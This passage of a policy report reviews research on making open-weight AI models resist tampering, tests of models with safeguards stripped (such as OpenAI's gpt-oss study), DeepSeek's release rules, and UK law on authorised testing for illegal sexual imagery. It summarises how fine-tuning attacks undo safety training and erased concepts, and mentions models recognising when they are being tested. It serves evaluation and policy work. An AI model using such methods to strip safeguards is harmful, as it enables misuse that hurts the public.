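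Results are also hard to compare when every team chooses its own attacks and measures. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, built a common test and applied it to 21 open-weight language models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five to which other researchers had already added a defence. The test covers nine kinds of tampering: two forms of harmless fine-tuning, which can damage safeguards by accident, six forms of harmful fine-tuning, and one attack that disturbs the model's internal processing as it runs without changing the weights. For each pairing of model and attack, software tried 40 variations and kept the most damaging. A scorer rated the answers from 0 to 1 for how fully, specifically and convincingly they met harmful requests. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general ability, since a model that complies but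 can no longer reason is little use to an attacker.

Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, with a worst-case score above 0.74. Among the five defended models, a variant of circuit breaking called CRL reduced accidental damage from harmless fine-tuning but made no difference to deliberate attacks. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on general ability before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, and some from answers in the wrong format. In smaller trials, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper with as those with 8 billion.

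Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to each of three models. Two of the defences reduced the Llama models' general ability to roughly that of guessing and still left them open to attack. With most of the others, the models' harmfulness scores after the attack were within 0.04 of those of the undefended models. The defences worked better against a deliberately weak attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the training data was harmful. Once tuned for that attack, a defence called Booster cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. This tuned defence is no use against someone with the weights, who can choose a stronger attack. It could help a company that lets customers fine-tune a hosted model, because the company can limit the number of steps and screen the data.

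Attackers can also keep training for longer. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) applied six defences to four models and ran the same attack at three training speeds for 3,375 steps. All 72 runs made the model more harmful than it was at the start. On one model at the highest speed, the defended versions finished between 0.515 and 0.527 on the same kind of harmfulness scale, and the undefended one at 0.528. One defence kept one model's harmfulness from rising above 0.069 throughout, but that model was much less capable than its undefended counterpart from the start. Each run used a single dataset and was not repeated, so the exact figures are less reliable than the general pattern.

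### What it costs to undo a safeguard

Researchers usually measure tamper resistance in training steps, but officials need to know what those steps cost. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. At an illustrative price of one cent per step, a tenfold improvement in tamper resistance, from 300 steps to 3,000, would raise the attacker's computing bill from $3 to $30, and only the first person to alter the model would have to pay it.

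The attacker also needs suitable training data, though Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of an obstacle this is. Each training step costs more on a larger model, so resisting a given number of steps adds more to the attacker's costs on a very large model than on the small ones in most of these tests. But a safeguard that adds only $30 to the attacker's computing costs should not affect a decision about whether to release a dangerous model.

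### Erasing concepts from image generators

Developers of image generators face the same problem. Most of these generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture in stages. At each stage, the model uses the prompt to predict which part of the current image is noise, and removes some of it. Concept erasure changes the model's weights to shift this prediction for prompts about an unwanted concept, for example towards the prediction for a harmless prompt, so that the model produces a different picture.

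*AEGIS* (2026) measures how strong an erasure is by how far the altered model's predictions shift from the original's, both for a concept such as nudity and for its synonyms. If the prediction for "nudity" shifts a lot but the predictions for related words hardly change, the developer has removed the model's association with that one word and left most of the concept in place.

Stronger erasure can damage other images, because a generator uses the same learned features of bodies and skin to produce a nude, a swimmer and a family portrait. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) therefore tests its method and eight earlier ones on how often attacks brought the concept back and how well the model still handled harmless requests, such as one for a photo of a person after nudity had been erased. A developer could get a perfect score for erasure by ruining the generator, so any report on concept erasure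 should give both results.

Concept erasure has not proved durable. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) found that existing methods work well against text prompts, much worse against other kinds of input, and almost fail in its hardest setting. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) concludes from earlier evaluations that many methods leave traces of the concept in the model. *M-ErasureBench* also introduced a repair that reduced how often the concept reappeared by up to 40% in the hardest setting, but it is a separate module that anyone with the weights can leave out.

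Concept erasure is therefore most useful on a hosted generator that accepts only text, where it adds a layer of protection behind the filters. On an open-weight generator, it may deter people who give up when a typed request fails. It is unlikely to hinder offenders who already fine-tune image models, or people who use the copies those offenders share. Much of the evidence comes from old models. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* used Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 2022, and its results may not apply to today's larger image and video generators.

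### Is there a ceiling?

Some researchers think these defences are weak because developers have put little effort into them. Casper and colleagues suggest running tamper-resistance training for much longer, starting it during the original training, and simulating a wider range of attacks. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) offers some support for this view. Its method, PATCHER, simulates attacks of several hundred steps during training and reduces computation by reusing each one for many rounds of defence. Training against 50-step attacks gave little protection, while training against 300-step attacks gave much more. After a 2,000-step attack, the defended model gave harmful answers to 18% of test requests, compared with 56% for a model with ordinary safety training.

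The same experiments show that the gain can be narrow. The 18% came from an attack that drew on the same collection of harmful examples as the rehearsals. When the attack used a different collection, the figures were 71% and 76%. Rehearsals longer than 300 steps brought diminishing returns, and the protection weakened as the attacker's dataset grew. These are the developers' own results, mostly for a model with only 1.5 billion parameters.

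Another approach is to change where a model stores hazardous knowledge, so that the developer can cut it out. *Beyond Data Filtering* steers the knowledge into a chosen set of weights during the original training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves biological and other hazardous knowledge into removable parts of a model, which the developer keeps in place during its usual fine-tuning and takes out before delivery. Most of the removal's effect survived this fine-tuning, whereas other methods lost most of theirs. However, someone who downloads the model can only fine-tune it after the parts have been taken out. When the team did the same, the model scored 9.6 to 20.2 points higher on biology than one fine-tuned with the parts in place, so the protection was weaker.

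Other researchers suspect that resistance added after training can provide only limited protection. Zloczower and colleagues reviewed 15 defences and found that each protects against a narrow range of attacks, such as those resembling a short simulated attack or those that change the weights only slightly. Nothing ensures that the protection holds outside that range, and attackers can choose how far to go after seeing the finished model.

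Rosati and colleagues make the argument mathematically, treating tamper resistance as a way of slowing fine-tuning. The more sharply a model's error changes when its weights change, the smaller the steps that training can safely take. Their method, SpecDef, makes the error change so sharply that useful steps become almost impossible, while the model's answers stay the same. They proved that SpecDef slows ordinary fine-tuning, but also that an attacker who knows enough about the defence can restore the normal speed with effort that grows only in proportion to the size of the model. The second result applies to a broad class of defences, including SpecDef, but not to defences that work in other ways, which the team recommends looking for.

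The evidence so far favours the sceptics on safeguards added to a finished model. It is less clear whether starting earlier would work better, because filtering shows that choices made during the original training can have a larger effect, and few teams have tried hardening a model at that stage. A team could go a long way towards settling the question by hardening copies of the same large model with 1, 10 and 100 times a baseline amount of computing, starting during the original training for some copies and afterwards for others. Outside testers would then look for the cheapest attack that restored the harmful ability and left the model useful. If the cost of that attack kept rising as the computing used for hardening increased, the optimists would be right. If it levelled off at a few hundred dollars, further spending on the same methods would be hard to justify. The team would also test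 a model trained on filtered data. If a hardened model regained the harmful ability much sooner than the filtered one, that would show that hardening had left the knowledge in place.

### What a funder should require

Before accepting any claim of tamper resistance, a funder can ask for tests by people who did not build the defence, who know exactly how it works and who are free to choose their attacks. These testers should repeat each attack several times, continue it well past the length that the developer trained against, and run the same attack on an undefended copy for comparison. They should measure general ability before and after. They should also try attacks other than fine-tuning, since *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model themselves may be able to get round its safeguards with fewer resources without changing the weights. The results should include the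 money, working time and data used, as well as the number of steps.

A claim of tamper resistance should state its limits. Qi and colleagues point to the ratings that certify safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstood an expert with a specified set of common tools for 15 minutes, and nobody takes it to mean that the safe is impossible to open. A comparable claim for a model might be that three outside specialists, with $5,000 of computing and two weeks, did not restore its knowledge of a named subject above a stated score, and that the defence lowered its general ability by two points. A funder can compare those limits with the resources of the people it is worried about, but it can't do so if the claim is only that the model is "tamper-resistant".

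## Testing models with their safeguards removed, and deciding on release

The safeguards that developers add to a finished model rarely survive a determined attack, so a developer deciding whether to publish weights needs to know what the model can do without them. Before 2025, developers of open-weight models usually estimated the risk by counting how often the released model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's researchers object that a determined attacker would not use the model as released. Refusal counts can therefore be misleading. On one set of long-form biology questions, OpenAI's own model, gpt-oss, scored zero as released because it refused to answer. After the researchers trained it further, it scored higher than the human expert benchmark of about 20%.

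Testers can reveal dangerous abilities that safeguards hide by attacking the safeguards first, which is called a tampering evaluation. Tse and colleagues explain that ordinary testing gives only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour, while simulated tampering gives a better idea of the upper bound. They also cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous abilities more in larger models. Testers therefore can't rely on a reassuring result from a small model to judge a larger one.

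### How to run the test

Testers first choose a specific harm and ask which missing ability stops most people from causing it. In biology, this might be working out why an experiment failed, which textbooks seldom explain. A model could therefore get an alarming score on a test of textbook facts while adding little to what a search engine provides. The law generally bars testers from producing abuse images, so they have to measure a harmless substitute.

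They then decide how much skill, data, time and money to assume the attacker has. These resources should match those of the most capable person likely to share an altered copy with others.

Next, the testers put the same questions to three versions of the model: one as released, one with its refusals removed, and one that has also had extra training in the subject. If removing refusals produces most of the rise in the score, the knowledge was already in the released model and many people could get it out. If most of the rise comes from the extra training, an attacker needs good data and more computing power. Each version should have the tools a real attacker would add, such as a web browser.

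Testing a model against one form of attack is not enough. Shared sets of attacks such as TamperBench help, but specialised models may need their own. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) examined biology models whose developers had left hazardous data out of training. Researchers could predict the effects of mutations and the virulence of viruses from the internal representations of one such model, Evo 2, without fine-tuning it. The predictions were about as good as those from a model trained on unfiltered data.

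To interpret the scores, testers need results on the same questions from the best available open-weight and hosted models, and from human experts if possible. Ideally they would attack those models too, since comparing an attacked model with untouched ones exaggerates how much the model being tested adds.

Their report should give margins of error, list the attacks they did not try, and say whether the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested. Tse and colleagues say such recognition is increasingly common. The same framework calls for new tests whenever the developer materially changes the model's training, design or tools, or the way it will be released.

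### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI published the most complete public example in August 2025. Its researchers tested a nearly final version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the company's two open-weight models. They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then played the attacker, using OpenAI's most effective internal training methods. They covered biology and cybersecurity but not self-improvement, the third severe risk the company tracks, because they thought the model was far from dangerous in that area.

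Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could already get, to create a known biological threat. The researchers tested how close an attacked gpt-oss would come to this threshold and whether it would outperform models that people could already use. They compared it with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's hosted o3, which the company had placed below High. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to approximate what someone might get by evading its safeguards.

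Further training easily brought the model's refusal rate for unsafe requests close to 0%, and the model kept its general abilities. For biology, the researchers also gave it specialist training and practice with a web browser. They ran four tests of their own and four more with help from the non-profit SecureBio.

| Biology test | Attacked gpt-oss compared with o3 | Attacked gpt-oss compared with open-weight models |
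|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | One point better | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers on creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting protocols that are not online | Worse | Better than all three |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | Similar | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |

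The attacked model was worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for this. On most of the tests, at least one existing open-weight model matched or beat the released gpt-oss when gpt-oss had no browser.

For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles from student and other competitions, then tested it on professional-level puzzles and on five simulated networks, where an attack requires a long series of steps. After training, the score on the professional puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss outperformed o3. None of the models, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and clumsy use of tools. Other ways of improving the model's performance added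 no more than four percentage points.

The researchers also estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching downloaded code for flaws could perhaps make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would risk being noticed.

OpenAI concluded from its study that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already openly available but would not significantly advance them. In its summary of the study, OpenAI wrote that the results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

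### What the test could not show

The researchers probably overstated how much danger gpt-oss added, because they did not attack the other open-weight models or give them the same tools. But a better-prepared attacker might have got more from gpt-oss. The researchers' specialist datasets were small and their tools simple, and they did not try training the model on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

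gpt-oss scored lower than o3, which OpenAI had placed below High. This suggests that gpt-oss was below High too, but it does not show that releasing gpt-oss was as safe as offering o3, because o3 also has the safeguards of a hosted service.

The result will also go out of date even though the gpt-oss weights will not change, because people will attach better tools to them and find better ways to train them. Outsiders cannot fully repeat the test, because OpenAI withheld the attacked models and the details of its training. It had good reason to, since both would help attackers.

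No other developer of a leading open-weight model appears to have published a comparable test since. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, commissioned the closest one, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia AI tested the model with and without the extra safeguards of a hosted service. Without them, attacks that adapted to the model's responses lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Adding the safeguards improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, depending on the type of harm.

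These figures show how much protection a user loses by downloading the model instead of using the hosted service. But Concordia AI tested the model through a programming interface without altering its weights, so the results do not show what the model could do after fine-tuning for harm. Concordia AI also warned that the model often recognised some of the standard tests, which makes those results harder to interpret.

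Outside testing is becoming more common among Chinese developers. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that Tencent had two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, test its Hy4 model before release.

### Full-access audits

In a full-access audit, outside testers receive the model's weights and can modify them. The UK AI Security Institute ranks these audits alongside training data curation because they measure the risk accurately enough to inform the decision on release. The institute argues that testers who can only send requests and read answers cannot assess what happens when somebody changes the model.

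The institute's ratings are the best guesses of its safeguards researchers, who say that future research could change them. The researchers see some value in several other methods, but most of these have an obvious weakness.

| Method | Benefit | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to resist tampering | Suppresses harmful abilities | Attackers can undo current methods in minutes |
| Filters and monitoring tools released with the model | Prevent accidents and hinder unsophisticated users | Users can easily switch them off |
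| Tracing where a model came from | Helps investigators identify altered copies | People can evade it with some effort, and few hubs have built it in |
| Withdrawing a model from download | Slows its spread | Existing copies remain in use |
| Keeping the weights private | Strong protection against many risks | Loses the benefits of openness for research and competition |

A developer of open-weight models needs less secrecy during an audit of this kind than other companies do, because it plans to publish the weights anyway. But if the audit leads it to withhold the model, a leaked copy would let others use the model anyway. Auditors should therefore work on machines that the developer controls.

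The auditors also need independence and enough resources. Concordia AI's agreement with DeepSeek is a good model for independence. Concordia AI designed the tests, the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome, and DeepSeek could not review or veto the findings. A funder could ask for the same terms plus access to the weights. Resources are harder to secure. If the developer assumes an attacker with a million dollars of computing, an auditor with two weeks and a few thousand dollars cannot check the developer's conclusion.

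### Staged and tiered release

A developer that is unsure about a model can widen access in stages and stop if problems appear. It might start with vetted testers, then open a hosted service, then let approved users download the weights, and finally publish them. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI, which co-wrote their framework, released its GLM-5.3 model. Citing the risk of misuse, the company first had vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. It then widened access and offered a programming interface, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

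Early stages provide only part of the evidence needed for the last one. A hosted service shows what people ask for and which requests get past the filters, but not what they would do if they could alter the weights. Controlled downloads let users alter the weights, but a single approved user can leak the file. A developer can reasonably halt a release based on early findings, but a few months without incident on a hosted service is not enough to justify publishing the weights. The developer should also decide before the first stage which findings would stop it from moving to the next. Otherwise it will be tempted to proceed on schedule whatever it finds.

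Under tiered release, the level of risk determines how far a model may go through these stages. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a research organisation in Brussels, proposes such a scheme. Developers would share more capable models under the right conditions, and withhold or restrict them when there is a credible threat of misuse. They would open a model only if they had credible evidence that the risks could be effectively mitigated. Commercial pressure and a general belief in openness would not be good enough reasons.

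The proposal is limited to advanced models because open-weight models vary so widely. In July 2025, some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were about 400 times larger than others. A common scheme is meant to address the problem that one company can publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Meta, for example, published its most advanced open-weight models without a public assessment against its own safety framework.

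Tse and colleagues describe three release tiers in more detail. A model is in the green zone, and suitable for full release, only if its remaining risk is broadly acceptable even after someone maliciously alters the model. The developer restricts or stages access to a model in the yellow zone and suspends the release of one in the red zone.

Requiring evidence of safety puts the burden of proof on the developer. Safeguards in the weights are so easy to remove that the developer of a model with dangerous abilities will rarely be able to show that it has controlled the risk. The case for releasing weights will therefore usually depend on showing that the model lacks the dangerous ability, as it did for gpt-oss.

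### DeepSeek's release rule

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page policy that applies these ideas to its model releases. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company requires separate approvals to offer a model as a hosted service and to publish its weights. Before publishing any weights, it will remove the service-level safeguards and test the model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control.

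DeepSeek then assigns the model a level in each area by comparing it with the strongest open-weight model and the leading hosted models. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the overall benchmark ranking does not decide the level. A model with average general ability can therefore face the strictest conditions if it has a dangerous capability in one area.

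| Level | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading hosted models | Analysis against red lines; measures to reduce the risk; tests without service-level safeguards; consideration of staged release; approval by the ethics committee |
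| L3 | At or above the leading hosted models | Analysis showing a documented safety margin below the red lines; approval by the ethics committee |

DeepSeek takes its red lines, the outcomes it considers unacceptable, from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its ethics committee has at least seven members. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, they come from the company's own management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee may invite outside experts when necessary. The policy also requires the teams that evaluate models to be independent of those that release them.

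The safety margin at L3 is the most demanding part of the rule, but DeepSeek does not define it in numbers, so assessors could calculate different margins from the same test result. Suppose a red line corresponds to 60 points on a test, and a model scores 50 after an attack, with a margin of error of 4 points. The safety margin is one point if assessors allow another 5 points for better tools in future, and six if they don't. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and has not committed to publishing its full analyses, so outsiders could not tell which approach it had taken.

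The testing requirement also appears to leave a large gap. Press accounts describe tests without service-level safeguards, but none mentions fine-tuning the model for harm. A model tested without the service's filters still has its refusal training, so the released gpt-oss would have scored zero on the long-form biology questions in such a test, even though it could beat the experts after further training. DeepSeek could close the gap by requiring a tampering evaluation at L2 and L3.

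It is unclear whether DeepSeek's policy still applies. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article by the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), reports that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by 4 December, one day after publication. Guancha gave no reason for the removal. ChinaTechNews described the policy as current on 5 December and did not mention the removal. DeepSeek may have withdrawn the policy or may be revising it. Until the company explains, officials can use the document as an example of how to write a release rule, but should not rely on it as a commitment.

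### The trouble with a moving reference point

DeepSeek's levels depend on what other developers have released, so the conditions for a given model can become looser without any change in its abilities. Suppose a careless competitor publishes a model that can give serious help with a biological attack. If DeepSeek then builds a slightly weaker model, that model falls into L1, where the policy requires no red-line analysis. Similarly, at the top of the scale, a model that would have been L3 one year may be only L2 the next as hosted models improve.

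Concordia AI's assessment of V4 Pro shows how easily a capable model could be classed as L1 under the new policy. Concordia AI rated the model below the best open-weight and hosted models in all five areas it tested, which would probably make the model L1. But it also found that V4 Pro exceeded human benchmarks on some biology tests and could help people find and exploit software vulnerabilities.

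The main argument for a relative rule is that it tracks marginal risk, because withholding a model prevents little harm if people can already download an equally capable one. A developer that withholds a model also loses users to competitors that may take less care. This argument is sound but limited, and it is a good reason not to require the most expensive tests for every minor release.

Two models with similar scores may not be equally useful to an attacker. OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that how easy a model is to fine-tune and run, and how often it makes factual errors, could also matter. A slightly weaker model that runs on an ordinary computer could reach many more people than the current leader. Comparing scores also ignores the cumulative risk from successive releases. DeepSeek's policy partly addresses this, since 程 (2026) reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that the company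 will record each model's marginal and cumulative contributions to risk. But neither this account nor the others mentions a level of cumulative risk that would stop a release.

A better rule would use the comparison with other models to decide how much testing a model needs, and a fixed limit to decide whether to release it. Tse and colleagues come close to this, recommending lighter evaluation for models well below the frontier but suspending the release of any model that crosses a red line, whatever competitors have published. DeepSeek could do the same by adding a short red-line check at L1. If a model failed the check and the only grounds for releasing it were that an equally dangerous one was already available, the company would have to make that case openly instead of approving the release as routine.

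## Permission to test for illegal sexual imagery

If a generator fails a test for child sexual abuse material, it produces an illegal image, and the tester may have committed a crime by asking for it. Testers have no safe substitute for this request. With hacking, by comparison, they can set a model puzzles on an isolated network, and no one is harmed if it solves them.

In the UK it is an offence to make or possess a realistic image of child sexual abuse, even if the child does not exist, and wanting to improve a safeguard is not a defence. Narrow defences cover the intelligence agencies, the communications regulator Ofcom, and people who can prove that they needed to make an image to prevent or investigate crime. A developer might persuade a court that its testing prevented crime, but only after being charged. The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) says that companies are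 legally blocked from testing for this material, or face significant legal risk if they do. They therefore cannot tell when a safeguard fails or whether a repair has worked.

The memorandum applies the same description to extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate imagery. The obstacle is smaller for intimate images of adults because adults, unlike children, can let testers use their photographs. But tests with volunteers' photographs do not show whether a generator would refuse to undress a celebrity or a stranger.

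### Testing indirectly

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) helped shape the new UK law on testing. According to AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, most companies have had to rely on indirect and imperfect methods. One is to check separately whether a generator will produce sexual images of adults and whether it will produce ordinary images of children. A generator that cannot produce any sexual content is unlikely to produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM), at least until someone alters it.

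Separate tests reveal much less about a generator that can do both, such as a general-purpose one that allows lawful adult content, because they do not show how readily it might combine the two. Protection then depends on refusals and filters, which the developer cannot lawfully try to defeat. Even a simple check that the service blocks an obvious request may produce an illegal image if the block fails, and the developer most needs to know about such failures.

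Testers can also use a harmless substitute, such as the images of children wearing glasses in the tests by Creţu and colleagues. This tests whether a model can combine concepts, but a service's filters may treat the substitute differently from a real attempt at abuse. Indirect tests also provide little evidence about older teenagers, who are easily mistaken for adults, or about whether a service would turn a photograph of a real child into a sexual image.

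Direct testing would answer these questions, but it takes many attempts. If 3,000 independent attempts produce no illegal images, testers can be 95% confident that attempts of that kind succeed less than about once in 1,000. If the true rate were one in 100, the same test would produce about 30 illegal images. A useful permission therefore has to cover deliberate and repeated production of such images, as well as occasional accidental production.

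### The UK's technology testing defence

Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows the Secretary of State to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to specified offences. Testers could check whether a technology can create illegal material, or investigate whether somebody has built or adapted it for that purpose. According to the government's factsheet on the Act, approved organisations could also possess CSAM generators, which the Act otherwise bans, to find out what the generators can do.

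The government first proposed a power covering only CSAM. In November 2025 the Home Office minister Lord Hanson said in a letter, *Crime and Policing Bill* (2025), that ministers were widening it to other kinds of child abuse material, such as advice on grooming, and to extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate imagery. The scheme therefore covers text models as well as image generators. The defence can cover the following acts in England and Wales.

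| Material | Acts the defence can cover |
|---|---|
| CSAM | Making, possessing or distributing indecent photographs of children, including realistic AI images; possessing other prohibited images of children; offences involving CSAM generators; possessing guidance on abusing children |
| Extreme pornography | Possessing it; possessing or publishing pornographic images of strangulation or suffocation |
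| Non-consensual intimate imagery | Creating a fake intimate image of an adult, asking someone to create one, or sharing an intimate image |
| Obscene or indecent material in general | Publishing an obscene article; sending indecent messages over a public network |

Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own lists, and the Northern Irish one contains no specific offence about intimate images of adults. All three lists omit the Act's new offence of making, adapting or supplying a nudification tool. A tester who altered an ordinary generator to test how easily it would undress people in images might therefore have to rely on the separate defences to that offence, one of which covers work to prevent crime. The Secretary of State can add offences to the lists with Parliament's approval.

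Section 111 sets no qualifications for testers. The government's press release *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as candidates, and the memorandum adds government officials. AISI expects ministers to authorise only a few organisations.

The regulations can attach conditions to an authorisation, or leave the Secretary of State to set them case by case. They can also let ministers suspend or withdraw an authorisation, charge fees to recover the scheme's costs, and prosecute testers who breach their conditions, with a fine as the maximum penalty. The fees could matter to small non-profits and university groups, and a funder could pay them.

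Section 111 has no rules on how testers should keep or destroy material. According to the memorandum, the original clause mentioned keeping information. The final text covers activities "in connection with" testing, which probably includes storage, but any limits must come from the regulations or the conditions. It is also unclear whether a developer could use the images from a failed test to train a better filter, since that would be repairing the model rather than testing it.

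Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026 and applies throughout the UK, but it protects nobody until ministers make the regulations. They must first consult the Scottish and Northern Irish authorities on devolved matters, and both Houses of Parliament must then approve a draft. By early December 2026 there was no sign that ministers had made any regulations or authorised anyone. A developer that tests for CSAM today therefore appears to have no more protection than it had before the Act.

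Once the regulations exist, ministers can authorise individual testers without a vote in Parliament. The Home Office argues that the conditions will be technical and that authorisations must be able to change quickly. This is a good reason not to hold a vote on each tester. But Parliament could approve the regulations without seeing the rules on storage and staff welfare if ministers leave those rules to individual authorisations.

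### Leaks and the welfare of testers

Tests can create new illegal material, and some of it could leak. The government has promised to convene a group of experts to help design safeguards against leaks and to support the researchers' wellbeing. AISI and the Home Office are to consult industry, child-safety organisations, police and academics on the detailed conditions.

A leaked image could harm a real child if testers had used that child's likeness. It could also waste investigators' time, because police have to work out whether the child in a realistic image exists and is in danger. Testers could reduce this second risk by giving the Internet Watch Foundation a hash of each image before deleting it, so that analysts would recognise any leaked copy.

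A leaked model would be worse, because people could use it to make unlimited new images. The danger is greatest in tampering evaluations, so testers should run these on isolated machines and delete the altered weights when they finish. Regulators should also be very reluctant to let testers train a model on real abuse images, because this would use victims' images again to answer a question that testers can often approach in other ways.

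Quickly destroying the images reduces the risk of a leak, but it makes the findings harder to check. Testers could keep an encrypted record of the requests and settings so that another authorised team could repeat the test. This record would need strict protection, because offenders could reuse any requests that defeated the model's safeguards.

Looking at abuse images can distress testers, and automated detectors are too unreliable to replace them entirely. Blurred images, short shifts, counselling and the freedom to stop without harming their careers can help protect them. Sending the work to a few specialist organisations would also expose fewer people than having every developer set up its own team. The Internet Watch Foundation already employs analysts who assess such material and has said it is ready to test models.

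### Whether testing should be compulsory

Child-safety groups welcomed the defence but wanted testing to be mandatory. The NSPCC, a British children's charity, said testing "cannot be optional", according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* (2025). The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2026) calls for a law requiring developers to test AI systems before release, to ensure that people cannot adapt them to generate CSAM. It cites a poll in which more than four in five UK adults wanted regulation to make AI systems safe by design. The poll shows broad support for regulation, but not necessarily for mandatory testing.

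Baroness Kidron proposed such a duty in the House of Lords. In the March 2026 debate recorded in Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), she called the government's defence "permission, not obligation". Her Amendment 209 would have required online services, including generative AI services, to assess the risk that people would use them to make CSAM. Providers regulated under the Online Safety Act, the UK's main law on harmful online content, would have had to report any risk to Ofcom within two working days, according to the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill*. Providers would also have had 14 days to reduce the risk. The National Crime Agency would have dealt with companies outside the Act.

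Supporters argued that voluntary commitments and later enforcement come too late for the child in the image. One peer added that a legal duty would help parents who sued a company for damages. Lord Davies of Gower, for the opposition, supported the aim but asked what standard the assessments would have to meet, how they could be consistent across companies of very different sizes, and what would happen if an assessment was superficial.

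The government had earlier objected that the duty would burden Ofcom and the National Crime Agency and create legal uncertainty by duplicating the Online Safety Act. It preferred to bring more AI services under that Act. Baroness Kidron replied that officials had told her the government's alternative would cover only chatbots. The power Parliament eventually passed, in section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, is broader and lets ministers impose risk-assessment and safety duties on any internet service that can generate AI content. Ministers must report on progress by 31 December 2026 unless they publish draft regulations first. But a model running on someone's own computer is not an internet service, so these duties may not reach a developer that only publishes weights.

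The campaigners are right that permission alone will mostly attract developers that already take the problem seriously. But a duty to test directly would be unworkable while nobody may lawfully do so, or if hundreds of developers had to comply and only a handful of organisations were authorised to test. A more practical rule would require every developer of a capable image or video generator to assess the risk, starting with indirect tests. If a model could depict both sexual content and children, its developer would then have to send it to an authorised tester before release. The rule would also need to cover altered models, since AISI warns that checks on a base model before release cannot fully prevent misuse, especially of open-weight models.

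### The United States

US federal law presents a similar obstacle. Section 1466A of the criminal code bans producing or possessing obscene images of child sexual abuse, whether or not the child exists. Someone charged with possession has a defence if they had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. This may help someone who finds an image by accident, but it is little use to a team whose test might produce 30.

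The US appears to have no federal equivalent of the UK defence. The PROACTIV AI Data Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would encourage developers to screen their training data for abuse material and make that filtering easier, but it would not settle whether they may check what a finished model produces. A UK authorisation also would not protect British testers from prosecution in other countries where they had staff or servers.

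### Safe harbours for other research

A safe harbour legally protects researchers who probe models in good faith. BILETA (2026), an association of academics in law and technology, proposed one to the UK government for researchers who attack high-risk models to find their weaknesses. Such testing may breach a company's terms of service as well as the criminal law. Many services forbid users from trying to evade safeguards, so a company could close a researcher's account or sue after receiving an unwelcome report.

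Companies can remove much of this risk by promising not to punish researchers who follow published rules, report problems privately and protect users' data. But a company cannot waive the criminal law, so its promise would not protect anyone who generated CSAM. A statute that protected anyone acting in good faith would be too broad, because offenders caught with abuse images could claim to be researchers. For CSAM, it is therefore better to authorise named organisations in advance. A broader safe harbour suits research where the test creates nothing illegal, such as checking whether a chatbot refuses to help with fraud.

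### What a workable permission must specify

- **Testers:** who qualifies, and whether they may test on behalf of developers that have no authorisation.
- **Legal scope:** which offences and places the permission covers, and whether testers may possess or alter models as well as create images.
- **Limits on the test:** how much material testers may create, and whether they may ever use real abuse images or the likeness of a real child.
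- **Use of the results:** whether developers may train filters on failed outputs, who must receive the findings, and how soon the developer must act on them.
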